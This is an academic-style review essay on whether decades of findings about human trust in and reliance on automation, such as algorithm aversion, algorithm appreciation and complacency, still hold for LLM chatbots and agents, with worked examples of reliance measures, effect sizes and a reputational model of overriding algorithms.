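# Do Findings About Human Trust in Automated Systems Last When the Technology Changes?

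## The findings in question and what it means for them to last

Since the 1980s, psychologists and engineers have studied how people decide whether to follow, check or ignore machines that give advice or make decisions, a subject usually called trust in automation. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review that researchers still rely on, defines automation broadly as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. This definition covers both cockpit alarms and chatbots. But most of the well-known results come from work with alarms, autopilots and statistical formulas, while many people now take advice from large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and answer in ordinary language, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It is not obvious that the older results apply to LLMs, and perhaps only some do.

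People who watch a forecasting algorithm make mistakes tend to drop it for a human forecaster, even when they have also watched it beat that human. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named this pattern. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports what sounds like the reverse. People move further towards numerical advice when they believe it comes from an algorithm than when they believe it comes from other people.

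The remaining finding is that people who monitor a dependable machine while they have other work to do stop checking it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) call this complacency in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They link it to automation bias, in which people use a machine's output in place of their own checking, and so act on wrong advice or miss what the machine misses. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground.

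Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation contradict each other less than their names suggest. As Logg and colleagues point out, participants in the 2015 experiments who had seen no forecasts chose the algorithm more often than the human. Seeing the algorithm err put people off. Later authors still cite the paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general, and "algorithm aversion" now usually means preferring a human's judgement when the algorithm's is as good or better. So a new study in which people happily take a chatbot's advice may refute this broader claim without contradicting the original finding.

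The meaning of "algorithm" in these studies also matters. Dietvorst and colleagues use the word for any evidence-based forecasting formula or rule, and their participants dealt with a statistical model. Logg and colleagues used a very simple algorithm, an average of other people's guesses. Because they could truthfully describe that average as the work of an algorithm or of people, they gave their groups the same number and varied only the description. The word "algorithm" probably calls to mind something different for people who talk to a chatbot every day than it did for those participants.

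### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is the behaviour of following the machine's output, accepting it, or handing over the task. Lee and See borrow from social psychology the idea that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often they don't allow it, as when an operator trusts an automatic controller but has no time to switch it on, or finds that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect whether trust leads to reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, add that someone may have little trust in a system and have to rely on it anyway.

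Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust and reliance in the same people and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low. More trusting people did not necessarily rely on the automation more. This is consistent with Lee and See, who hold only that trust guides reliance without determining it, and one person may still rely more on a machine as their own trust in it rises. But neither can be inferred from the other. One reason is that reliance also depends on how people judge their own ability. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) gave 249 people logic questions with advice from an AI system, and those who overestimated their own performance relied on the advice less.

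Whether findings about attitudes last is therefore a separate question from whether findings about behavior last. A survey in which trust in AI falls from one year to the next does not show that people use AI less or check it more. An experiment in which people accept as many wrong answers from a chatbot as pilots once accepted from a faulty aid does not show whether the two groups have similar attitudes.

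Calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and how reliable the system is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. Calibration can change when the machine's reliability changes, even if the person stays the same. Someone who follows nine recommendations in ten relies far too much on a machine that is right 60% of the time, but about the right amount on one that is right 90% of the time. Even with the second machine, they may follow incorrect recommendations and reject correct ones. Lee and See use the term resolution for how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A person's trust can match a machine's average reliability quite well even if they have no idea where it fails.

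### How researchers measure reliance

When the advice is a number, the standard measure is weight of advice. The participant makes an estimate, sees the advice, and estimates again:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A person who first says 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway to the advice, which gives 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. A few people go past the advice or move away from it. A final answer of 230 would give 1.3, and one of 90 would give −0.1. Logg and colleagues follow earlier practice and count values above 1 as 1 and values below 0 as 0.

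People tend to give advice too little weight, whoever it comes from. In the earlier experiments that Logg and colleagues cite, people moved on average 30 to 35% of the way towards advice, although going halfway towards a randomly chosen adviser would generally have made them more accurate. A study that only compares a person's own judgement with an algorithm's therefore cannot separate distrust of algorithms from ordinary attachment to one's own opinion. It also needs a second group who get the same advice from a human. Measuring how far people move towards advice requires a first guess and a numerical answer, so the method does not work for someone who asks a chatbot to explain a contract.

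When a machine recommends one of a few options, researchers measure reliance by counting how often people accept or reject its recommendations. If a machine gives 20 yes-or-no recommendations and 5 are wrong, a person who accepts 3 of those 5 has an over-reliance rate of 60%. If the same person rejects 3 of the 15 right ones, their under-reliance rate is 20%. Researchers calculate the over-reliance rate only from cases in which the machine is wrong, so it is hard to measure when the machine is very accurate. A machine that errs once in 100 cases would probably make no errors in a 20-case experiment. The experimenter then has to plant errors, which makes the machine less accurate than the one participants use at home.

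Researchers also disagree about what to divide by. Raees and Papangelis examined 22 studies and found several competing ways to score the same behaviour. The formulas in their appendix divide by the number of cases in which the person's first answer differed from the machine's, and they count over-reliance only when the person gave up a right answer. Suppose the person in the example at first disagreed with 4 of the 5 wrong recommendations and 4 of the right ones, making 8 disagreements. The person gave up a right answer twice and kept a wrong one three times, so over-reliance is 2 in 8, or 25%, and under-reliance is 3 in 8, or 37.5%. Under these formulas, the person's main fault is relying on the machine too little, while the other way of scoring makes it relying too much.

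To compare studies that used different scales, researchers convert the results into an effect size, usually d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around the average. In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when they believed the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they believed it came from other people. The standard deviations were 0.37 and 0.35, so d is 0.15 divided by about 0.36, or 0.42. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random member of the algorithm group would have moved further toward the advice than a random member of the other group about 62 times in 100.

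The sign of d depends on the order of subtraction. From here on, the machine group comes first, so a positive d means that people favour the machine and a negative d means that they favour the human. The size of d depends on the spread as well as the gap. The same gap of 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.50 would give a d of 0.30. So d can shrink from one decade to the next because people differ more from each other, even if the average preference hasn't changed.

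### Four generations of machine

A technology generation here means a class of systems that people use in broadly the same way, though the boundaries between generations are rough. An older generation can remain in use after a newer one arrives. Pilots still fly with autopilots, for example, and what researchers learned about autopilots may still be entirely true of them. It is uncertain whether those findings also apply to newer generations.

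| Generation | Scope | How an error appears to the user | Form of the output, and room to question it | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms, autopilots, rule-based aids | One narrow function | A false alarm, a missed event, a wrong reading | A signal or a dial; no room | The user, or the machine within fixed limits |
| Statistical and machine-learning predictors | One kind of forecast or classification | A number that misses the outcome, once the outcome is known | A score, sometimes with reasons; little room | The user |
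| LLM chatbots | Almost any question in words | A false statement inside fluent prose | Conversation; the user can object, rephrase and ask why | The user |
| Agents: AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps | Whole tasks, such as writing and running software | A wrong step that the final result may hide | Conversation, though often after the fact | The machine, under supervision |

The visibility of errors matters most directly for aversion. In the first of the 2015 experiments, participants who saw the model perform went through 15 forecasts and learned the true outcome after each one, so they could easily see its mistakes. Chatbot users seldom get this kind of feedback. To notice a false claim in a well-written answer, they must already know it is false or check it. People might be as intolerant of machine error as ever but rarely show it, because they rarely notice the errors.

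Fluency is less new than it seems. Lee and See describe experiments from well before LLMs in which dominant people took more readily to software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this", while submissive people preferred more tentative wording. Phrasing had this effect even though programmers had written every phrase in advance. With LLMs, the wording now changes with the conversation, and the substance may change too. An alarm stays the same when a user objects to it, but a chatbot may offer a better argument, correct its answer, or abandon an answer that was right.

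*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) argues that trust-in-automation theory covers only part of how people respond to chatbots, partly because users have different motives and partly because a system with memory changes its behaviour in response to its user. An experiment on an autopilot can treat the machine as fixed, whereas the behaviour of a chatbot with memory in week ten depends partly on how the person has used it. Existing questionnaires have a related problem. According to *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), they often concentrate on whether a system functions reliably, and many leave out autonomy and interactivity.

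Newer automated systems are not always more autonomous than older ones. An autopilot acts, a forecasting model only advises, a chatbot mostly advises, and an agent acts again. Someone who supervises an agent through a long task is in some ways closer to a pilot watching instruments than to a student questioning a chatbot. The older findings about monitoring may therefore fit the newest systems better than the findings about advice do. But an autopilot has a small set of modes that a pilot can learn, while an agent may do the same task differently each time.

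### Four ways for a finding to last

In *Knowledge Decays*, Munger (2019) uses the term temporal validity for how well a result from one time holds at a later one. Researchers have statistical methods for carrying a result over to new settings, but these work by re-weighting conditions in the old data, so they cannot account for conditions that arise later. For example, Munger notes that studies of government censorship from before the mid-2000s could not estimate how smartphones would change its effects, because hardly anyone had one. Similarly, studies of cockpit alarms could not test how arguing with an automated system affects trust in it, because pilots cannot argue with an alarm.

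Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024), in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*, consider this view too pessimistic. They argue that much social change is people learning and adapting, and that researchers can study how people learn. Knowing why an effect occurs can also remain useful after the estimate of the effect is out of date. They give the example of the germ theory of disease, which in practice amounts to advice to look for a microorganism. This is still good advice even though many diseases have other causes.

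The disagreement is easier to handle if we separate the direction of an effect from its size. The direction is whether people favour the machine or the human, or whether they check more or less. The size is how strongly they do so. If d for algorithm appreciation fell from 0.42 to 0.10 with chatbots, the direction would be the same, but the effect would be less than a quarter as large. That might satisfy someone testing a psychological theory, but not a hospital deciding how many second readers to employ, because its decision depends on the size.

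Moderators are the features of a task, system, person or study that change an effect's size or direction, and they can persist or disappear independently of the effect itself. Logg and colleagues found that professionals who make forecasts for a living gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did. After some years of using LLMs, the professionals might come to give it as much weight as lay people do, while lay people's appreciation of algorithms stays the same. Moderators are also the hardest of the four to track, because each is a difference between two differences, and measuring one precisely takes a much larger sample than establishing the effect itself.

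The mechanism is the process that produces the effect. To explain aversion, Dietvorst and colleagues proposed that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. That could stay true while the behaviour reverses, if users no longer see the mistakes. The behaviour could also stay the same while the mechanism changes. For example, people in 2015 might have rejected a model's forecast because they had watched it fail, while people in 2026 might reject a chatbot's because they think using one looks lazy. Studies from the two years would find the same behaviour by coincidence, and their agreement would be a poor guide to future behaviour, since hiding the errors would have reduced aversion in 2015 but would do nothing in 2026.

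### When an old result and a new one differ

Suppose that an experiment from 2015 finds aversion and one from 2026, with a chatbot, finds appreciation. One possible explanation is that people have got used to AI. Jang and colleagues recall the economist Robert Lucas's point that estimated relationships change because people learn, and most participants today have used route planners and recommendation systems for years.

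But the machine has changed too. If the chatbot gives better advice than the old model did, people who follow it more often may be applying the same standards as before to a better adviser. The task or the measure may also have changed. Logg and colleagues found that appreciation weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own instead of another person's, so the choice of comparison can change a result even when nothing has changed over time. Likewise, the two ways of scoring the 20 cases above give different results for over-reliance. Finally, the first result may have been false from the start because of chance, a small sample, or journals' preference for striking findings. The second result can be false for the same reasons, but people forget this more easily because it is newer.

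Different designs rule out different explanations. A direct replication repeats the old study with the same procedure and materials, so the machine and the task stay fixed. If the result differs, either the people have changed or one of the two results was a fluke, though a phrase like "statistical model" may also no longer suggest the same thing to the people reading it. A conceptual replication tests the same idea with different materials, such as a chatbot in place of a statistical model. The finding looks robust if the results agree, but all the explanations remain open if they don't. An experiment that gives comparable people an old machine and a new one on the same task rules out changes in the people, but it can't show how people behaved in 2015.

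Researchers also differ in how they first explain a failed replication. Rubin (2026), in *Contained Experiments, Reproducibility Crisis?, Six Types of Metascience, and Personal Predictions*, describes a distinction that Munger has since drawn between contained experiments, where scientists expect the same procedure to give the same result, and uncontained ones, where they expect results to vary with time and place. They suspect an error when a contained experiment fails to replicate, but a difference in context when an uncontained one does. A reader's comment under Rubin's post adds that the original and repeat results may both be true, because the phenomenon changed between the two experiments.

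That explanation is entirely plausible for research on fast-changing machines, but researchers could use it to defend any finding that fails to repeat, so it needs separate evidence that the change happened. For aversion, this could be a direct comparison over time showing that later participants forgive the same forecasting error, from the same kind of model, more readily than earlier ones did.

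## Theories that predict whether trust findings will last

Researchers seldom wrote their theories of trust as forecasts, but most of the theories imply something about how long findings will last. If people respond to machines as they do because of how the brain evolved, thirty years of change in computing should not alter those responses. Some findings could stop holding within weeks if people are instead responding to novelty.

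### A brain older than the computer

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass made the strongest claim that findings will last in the 1990s, with their theory that Computers Are Social Actors (CASA). Heyselaar (2023) explains their reasoning in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. For nearly all of human history, rich social behaviour came only from living creatures, mostly other people, and the brain evolved quick, automatic reactions to it. Computers began to give off similar cues only in the 1990s, too recently for a separate reaction to evolve. So people react to praise from a computer as they would to praise from a human.

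Reeves and Nass distinguished this automatic reaction from anthropomorphism, the conscious belief that a thing has human traits. They thought anthropomorphism took effort, so tired or distracted people would not keep it up. The automatic reaction requires no belief about the machine, so their theory predicts that a programmer who knows a computer has no feelings will still be polite to it, and just as polite after twenty years in the job. Reeves and Nass reported such responses in every group they had tested and held that age and knowledge made no difference.

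Slow evolution doesn't show that people's social reactions to technology are fixed, because evolution also gave people the ability to learn which cues to ignore, and that learning takes much less than a lifetime. Most people have learned to talk over a recorded voice on the telephone, though it sounds like a person. Heyselaar repeated a 1994 experiment on politeness to computers and found no politeness, which suggests that this reaction may not survive practice.

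This matters for trust because Lee and See start from a similar premise. They say trust influences reliance because people respond to technology socially, but the rest of their theory could probably stand without that premise. They argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for anyone to understand the system completely. People then need some rough attitude to go by, whether or not they respond to the machine socially.

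### Responses that wear off

Heyselaar proposes that people respond socially to technology when they have little experience with it. People tend to rate unfamiliar technology more favourably than older technology, but the advantage fades. Robot tutors at first taught children more than conventional methods did, but the gain had shrunk after three weeks. In another study that Heyselaar cites, people who talked to a chatbot over three weeks rated the relationship lower on intimacy, believability and likability with each conversation.

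On this account, Reeves and Nass's findings reflect the early 1990s. Their participants used computers every day, mainly for email and word processing, but a computer that behaved socially was new to them. Heyselaar sorts later studies in the same way. People responded socially to a talking navigation system in 2005, to Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, and to a lost robot that asked for help in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021.

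However, this sorting came after the results, and it is hard to see why a text chatbot in 2003 was more familiar than a talking navigation system in 2005. If researchers call a technology novel whenever the social effect appears, no result can count against the theory. They need a separate measure of familiarity, such as how many hours each participant has spent with similar systems.

The account also doesn't distinguish between a person getting used to a technology and a society getting used to it. A child who tires of a robot tutor in three weeks has got used to that robot, while the change over thirty years happened to a whole society. Someone who opens a chatbot for the first time in 2026 should be as enthusiastic as earlier first-time users if familiarity comes from personal use, but much less so if it comes from living among people who use chatbots. New features such as voice or memory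 might also restart the process of getting used to a chatbot.

Someone can also stop enjoying a chatbot but keep copying its answers out of habit, so the novelty account applies more to attitude questionnaires than to counts of how often people accept advice.

### Trust that follows the machine

In Lee and See's theory, trust in a machine depends on what people believe about its performance (how well it does the job), its process (how it works and whether that method suits the situation) and its purpose (why its designers built it). This rule could hold for decades even if how much people trust machines changes with every new one. For example, people could rely much more on a more accurate successor without any change in human psychology.

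The theory also implies that over-reliance and under-reliance, which Lee and See call misuse and disuse, need not fade as people get used to machines. Both depend on how far people's beliefs about a machine lag behind its current abilities. Someone who formed an opinion of a chatbot two years ago and has not revisited it since may now under-rely on a much better one.

Hoff and Bashir (2015) extended this approach after reviewing 127 studies from 2002 to mid-2013. They divided trust into dispositional, situational and learned layers. Zhang and colleagues, who use the model to study trust in automated vehicles, describe dispositional trust as a person's enduring tendency to trust automation, which varies with factors such as culture, age and gender. Situational trust depends on circumstances such as the task and the workload. Learned trust comes from experience with the system or similar ones.

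These layers probably change at different speeds. Learned trust can change in an afternoon, while a disposition may last most of a person's life. If so, an old finding about differences between cultures is more likely to hold for chatbots than an old finding about how much people trust a machine on average. This is an inference from the model, though, and the studies it is based on ended nine years before ChatGPT appeared.

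A user who cannot spot a false statement may take fluent prose as a sign of accuracy, and so trust a more fluent system more. Learned trust can explain this, but it can also explain any other result after the fact, since high trust can always be attributed to people thinking the machine was good. To test the theory, researchers have to measure people's beliefs about the machine separately from their trust in it. If people consider a forecasting model and an LLM equally accurate, equally suited to the task and equally well intentioned, but still trust one more, the theory is incomplete. One candidate for the missing factor, from the more recent Capability-Personalization Framework, is whether the task seems to call for attention to the individual case.

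### What happens when people expect mistakes

People also bring expectations to machines they have never used. Dzindolet and colleagues reported in 2003 that users begin with high trust in automated systems, presumably because they assume that machines hardly ever err. Researchers call this assumption the perfect automation schema. People who hold it often also believe that a machine that errs is broken and will err again, whereas a person who errs may just have had a bad day. Dietvorst and colleagues proposed that these two beliefs together explain why people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human after the same mistake.

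How much a machine's errors shock users depends on how many errors they expected. If the machine gets two of its first ten answers wrong, a user who expected one wrong answer in five has no reason to think worse of it, because that is exactly the expected rate. For a user who expected one wrong answer in 100, a result that bad should happen less than once in 200 tries.

Chatbots come with warnings that they make mistakes, and many users have noticed one. If these users now expect errors, the schema predicts that both parts of the old pattern will weaken. People will trust the system less at the start and lose less trust when it fails. Disappointed expectations would still lower trust, but errors would disappoint users much less.

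This may be too simple. A user can accept a general warning about errors and still not expect one in the answer on the screen. People may also expect different things from different machines. Someone who doesn't mind when a chatbot invents a quotation might still be appalled by a wrong sum from a calculator. In that case, the finding about forecasting models would still be true of them but would never have applied to LLMs. An experimenter could test this by asking people how many errors they expect from each kind of system, then showing them the same errors from both.

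### Overriding a machine to look skilled

Algorithm aversion may arise without any psychological bias. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) shows mathematically that fully rational workers will sometimes override an algorithm that outperforms them, because following it makes them look unskilled.

In the model, a worker predicts which of two equally likely outcomes will occur. Half of workers are high-skill and half are low-skill, and only the worker knows which. A high-skill worker's own judgement is right with probability v_H, a low-skill worker's with probability v_L, and the algorithm's recommendation with probability α. The algorithm is more accurate than a low-skill worker but less accurate than a high-skill one (v_L < α < v_H). The manager sees the algorithm's recommendation, the worker's forecast and finally the outcome, then estimates the probability that the worker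 is high-skill. The worker wants that estimate to be as high as possible because future pay depends on it.

Without the algorithm, workers report what they think, because an accurate forecast is the only way to look skilled.

With the algorithm available, the firm would do best if low-skill workers always copied it and high-skill workers always used their own judgement. But then only high-skill workers would ever disagree with the algorithm, so a manager who saw an override would be certain that the worker was high-skill, even if the forecast turned out wrong. A worker who followed the algorithm would look worse than average even when it was right. With v_H at 0.62, the manager's estimate of the probability that a worker was high-skill would be 0.62 / (1 + 0.62), or about 0.38, after a correct forecast that matched the algorithm, compared with 1 after any override. Every worker would want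 to override, so this arrangement cannot last.

Low-skill workers can't override every time they disagree either. An override would then reveal little about skill, and their frequent errors would count against them. Weitzner proves that there is exactly one stable outcome in which forecasts still tell the manager something about skill. High-skill workers always report their own judgement. When low-skill workers disagree with the algorithm, they follow it with a probability γ that lies strictly between 0 and 1. Its value is the one at which overriding (the left side below) and following (the right side) give them the same expected reputation:

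p × v_H / [v_H + (1 − γ)v_L] + (1 − p) × (1 − v_H) / [(1 − v_H) + (1 − γ)(1 − v_L)]
= p × (1 − v_H) / [(1 − v_H) + (1 − v_L) + γv_L] + (1 − p) × v_H / [v_H + v_L + γ(1 − v_L)]

Here p is the probability that a low-skill worker who disagrees with the algorithm is right, and each fraction is the manager's estimate of the worker after one combination of forecast and outcome.

Weitzner works through a case in which the low-skill worker is right 55% of the time, the algorithm 60% and the high-skill worker 62%. The solution is γ = 0.0148, so low-skill workers override the algorithm in more than 98% of disagreements, although it is right in 55% of them. Average accuracy is 58.5%, compared with 60% for the algorithm alone and 61% if workers used it efficiently. The firm gains almost nothing from the algorithm, because the same workers would also average 58.5% without it.

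Those forecasters are mediocre, but the argument also holds for excellent ones. If low-skill workers are right 80% of the time and high-skill workers 97%, the equation predicts that low-skill workers will override an algorithm that is right 85% of the time in about 79% of disagreements. If the algorithm is right 95% of the time, they will still override it in about 29% of disagreements, although it is right in 83% of them. Average accuracy is then 93.9%, again lower than the algorithm's 95%.

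Weitzner gives a general proof that aversion shrinks as the algorithm improves. Overriding a better algorithm is more likely to end in an error. High-skill workers also disagree with it less often, so an override is weaker evidence of skill. But aversion never reaches zero while some workers can still outperform the algorithm. If low-skill workers stopped overriding altogether, an override would be proof of skill, which would give them a reason to start again.

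The prediction holds only if some workers are better than the algorithm. Once the algorithm beats everyone, overriding it is no longer a sign of skill. But managers might believe for years afterward that their experts can still beat it, and that belief might be enough to keep workers overriding.

One remedy Weitzner considers is to show the recommendation only to the worker, so that the manager has nothing to compare the forecast with. But the people who maintain the algorithm need to see its output, and the firm would lose a way of finding out who is skilled. Pay that doesn't depend on performance would remove the motive, but it might attract mostly low-skill workers. Hiding the recommendation until the worker has answered would only recreate the situation without an algorithm. The problem is small where decisions are frequent, because the manager soon learns how skilled the worker is from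 their record.

An employee who privately asks a chatbot for help already has the first remedy, because the manager never sees the answer and the employee can take credit for it. The model therefore implies that the same person could resist the company's official system and rely heavily on a private one, even if both ran on the same LLM. The model's assumption that the algorithm's signal cannot depend on the worker's skill fits LLMs less well. Weitzner defends it partly by noting that firms often use the same LLMs. But skilled employees may get better answers by asking better questions, and using the system well could then become a sign of skill.

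The field evidence that Weitzner cites is suggestive. Shaffer and colleagues found in 2013 that patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerised recommendations. Angelova and colleagues found in 2023 that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, although Weitzner grants that some of this could be ordinary error. The model cannot explain aversion where nobody is judging the user, as in Weitzner's example of people reluctant to take automated investment advice. The participants in the 2015 forecasting experiments had no manager judging them either.

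### How fast findings go out of date

The problem of temporal validity affects all of these theories. Munger argues that findings lose their value at different rates in different subjects, and that in most of social science they have lost it slowly enough for other errors to matter more. This is not true of findings about online behaviour. Munger's later blog post *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* gives the example of a 2020 experiment in which researchers working with Meta replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. Instagram moved to a much more algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021, so the study described an outdated product when it came out in 2023. Trust researchers face the same problem when a company replaces a chatbot between an experiment and its publication.

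Replication alone can't measure how fast findings decay. Researchers first have to judge whether the repeat is similar enough to the original, and Munger points out that they have no rigorous rule for this. Even a perfect repeat gives measurements at only two points in time. If an effect halved between 2015 and 2025, it may have shrunk a little every year, or it may have kept its full strength until ChatGPT appeared and then dropped. These two patterns would support quite different predictions for 2030.

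Dimmery (2026), in *Social Science without Generalization*, presents a formula from joint work with Munger for the most that an effect could have changed:

largest possible change = L × (t₁ − t₀) + M × W

L is the most the effect can change in a year, and t₁ − t₀ is the number of years between the two times. W measures how much the population has changed, and M measures how strongly the effect can differ between kinds of people. If algorithm appreciation started at d = 0.42 and could move by at most 0.05 a year, then after ten years it could lie anywhere between −0.08 and 0.92, even if the population had stayed the same. Its direction would no longer be certain. Repeated studies can only put a lower bound on L, because they cannot show that the effect will never move faster than it has so far.

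The second part of the formula is easy to overlook. If enthusiasts take up chatbots first and everyone else follows, average trust among users can fall even if no one changes their mind. This is one reason Munger wants social scientists to do more plain description, such as surveys that repeat the same questions year after year.

A finding can also disappear because the original result was misinterpreted, rather than because it went out of date. Dimmery recalls a 2015 Facebook experiment on how to recruit people for surveys, with more than a million units and 32 languages. The effects differed clearly between groups, in a pattern that matched the difference between communal and individualistic societies. A bigger experiment in 2017 no longer found these differences. Facebook's translations had improved by then, and Dimmery concludes that the first result had reflected the survey system rather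 than culture.

In a later version of his argument, Munger says that applying a result to a new setting requires knowledge of that setting, and that nobody has such knowledge of the future settings that prediction concerns. Jang and colleagues reply that all causal inference rests on assumptions. Even a randomised experiment normally assumes that one participant's treatment does not affect another's outcome. People are confident about what a light switch will do tomorrow because they understand that its mechanism stays the same in ordinary use. Jang and colleagues argue that if Munger wants generalisation without strong assumptions, no research can provide it.

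In trust research, a mechanism can generalise even when the size of its effect does not. Slough's *External Validity and Evidence Accumulation* treats external validity as a relationship between the effects that mechanisms produce in different settings. In Weitzner's model, the share of disagreements in which people override the algorithm falls from 79% to 29% as the algorithm improves, though the mechanism stays the same. A researcher who knew the mechanism would have expected this fall, but could not have predicted it from the first figure alone.

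But that researcher has to know which mechanism is at work. Dimmery doubts that social scientists usually do, since the same economic game gives very different results in different laboratories and several theories explain those results about equally badly. Dimmery would use theory to generate hypotheses and keep testing them, while Munger calls theory the best guide to truly new settings. They mostly disagree about how much confidence existing theories deserve. Theories of trust do not yet deserve much, because several of them fit the old findings but make different predictions about future technology. Observations that test those conflicting predictions would help most.

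| Theory | Prediction for LLMs | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent social response | Experienced users react to social cues as strongly as new users do | Reactions to the same cues weaken with use |
| Novelty | Warmth and enthusiasm fade with familiarity, and may return with new features | Both stay level through months or years of use |
| Learned trust | Trust moves with beliefs about performance, process and purpose | People hold the same beliefs about two systems and trust them differently |
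| Perfect automation schema | Users who expect mistakes react less to each one | They drop the system after a mistake as readily as users who expected none |
| Reputation | Employees override good systems when a manager can see the advice, and follow them in private | Overriding is just as common when nobody else can see the advice |
| Temporal validity | Effect sizes from one generation are a poor guide to the next, by an unknown margin | Repeated studies find similar effect sizes across several generations |

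## Experiments on algorithm aversion, from forecasting models to chatbots

Experiments are a good way to find out when people reject machines, because the experimenter can control whether people see a machine fail and who they could turn to instead. The best-known experiments on algorithm aversion and appreciation date from 2002 to 2019, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Their participants dealt with automated aids, statistical models, averages of other people's guesses, or machines described only in written scenarios.

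### Watching a machine make mistakes

In 2003, Dzindolet and colleagues reported three studies of an automated aid in *The role of trust in automation reliance*. Students at Cameron University looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and said whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. They at first considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but then saw it make errors. The researchers concluded that trust helps to explain when people rely on automation. Logg and colleagues cite a 2002 paper by Dzindolet's team as evidence that people who have seen an algorithm err rely more on human judgement.

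In the first experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, 361 people in a university laboratory played an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done, as a percentile of their class. A quarter of them watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts, a quarter made 15 forecasts themselves, a quarter did both, and the rest skipped this stage. Everyone then made a single choice of whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the student's actual result earned a dollar.

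In the paid round, the model's forecasts missed by 22 percentiles on average, and the participants' missed by 27. Yet people who had seen the model perform chose it less often than people who had not. They also had less confidence in it, averaging about 2.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.1 among those who had not seen it perform. Participants who saw their own larger errors did not lose a significant amount of confidence in their own forecasts.

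The same thing happened when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, and again when people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers. Participants made almost twice as much error as the model on the airline task. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both the model and a human perform. The model did better for 83% of them, yet they were still among the people least likely to choose it.

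The size of the effect varied a great deal, however. The published test statistics allow a rough comparison, since dividing chi-squared by the number of participants and taking the square root gives the correlation between seeing both forecasters and choosing the human. The correlation was 0.38 for the business students, 0.23 when the alternative was another participant, and 0.12 for the airline task. Because similar earlier studies had given weaker results, the researchers repeated the airline experiment with 1,036 people. This direct replication succeeded, with a correlation of 0.15. Even with the same researchers and the same type of machine, the effect was about three times as large in one task as in another, so a chatbot experiment that found only a third of the original effect would not show that people have changed.

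High expectations explain part of the aversion. In the repeated airline experiment, people with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked only 6 correctly. Those who had watched it perform expected about 15. High expectations do not explain all of the aversion, however. Even among people who thought the model more likely than themselves to produce a perfect forecast, fewer chose it if they had seen it perform (55%) than if they had not (63%).

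Dietvorst and Bharti proposed a different explanation in 2020, that people become less sensitive to errors as the errors grow. Missing by 4 instead of 2 matters more to them than missing by 24 instead of 22. Someone who thinks this way may gamble on a human who is worse on average but might get very close. The effect was stronger when people believed that the algorithm would not give a near-perfect answer, so aversion should shrink as machines approach perfection. This is hard to reconcile with the 2015 data, in which participants thought the model had the better chance of a perfect forecast and many still rejected it.

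Logg and colleagues describe work by Dijkstra and others in which people considering logic problems agreed more with an argument when they thought it came from an "expert system" than when they thought it came from a human. In a 1999 follow-up, people kept this preference even after seeing the system err. Because some people already tolerated a machine's errors then, a single experiment in which people forgive a chatbot would not show that sensitivity to errors has disappeared.

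### Advice from a machine nobody has seen fail

Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments knew nothing about how well the algorithm had done before. In one experiment, 215 people forecast where ten songs would rank on a pop chart. Their average weight of advice was 0.37 when they thought the advice came from an algorithm and 0.21 when they thought it came from other participants. Another 286 people predicted how one person would judge another as a possible date, a task that seems poorly suited to a machine. Their average was still higher for advice they thought came from an algorithm, at 0.38 compared with 0.26 (d = 0.44).

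This result surprised experts. Logg and colleagues recruited 119 researchers through personal requests and the mailing list of a judgement and decision making society. They described the dating experiment to the researchers and asked them to predict its result, with more accurate predictions earning a better chance of winning $100. On average, the researchers expected participants to give 0.14 more weight to the human advice, but participants gave about 0.11 more to the algorithm. Even specialists had apparently come to accept the broad reading of the 2015 paper before LLMs gave anyone a reason to rethink it.

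People can appreciate an algorithm's advice more than a person's and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told some participants that their advice came from an algorithm that had drawn on the estimates of 314 people, and told others that it came from one person picked at random from those 314. The average of 314 estimates is so much better than one's own that the best policy is to adopt it outright, a weight of 1. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the single person's advice 0.24, when about 0.5 would have been right for the single person.

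### The alternative to the machine

Logg and colleagues also reused the materials from the 2015 airline task, but only the version in which nobody sees any forecasts. They asked 403 people to choose which estimate would determine their bonus. They found that 88% chose the statistical model's estimate over another participant's, and 66% chose it over their own.

The confidence ratings explain the gap. People were about equally confident in the model whether they were comparing it with themselves or with someone else (3.72 and 3.80 out of 5), but they were more confident in their own estimates (2.86) than in another participant's (2.53).

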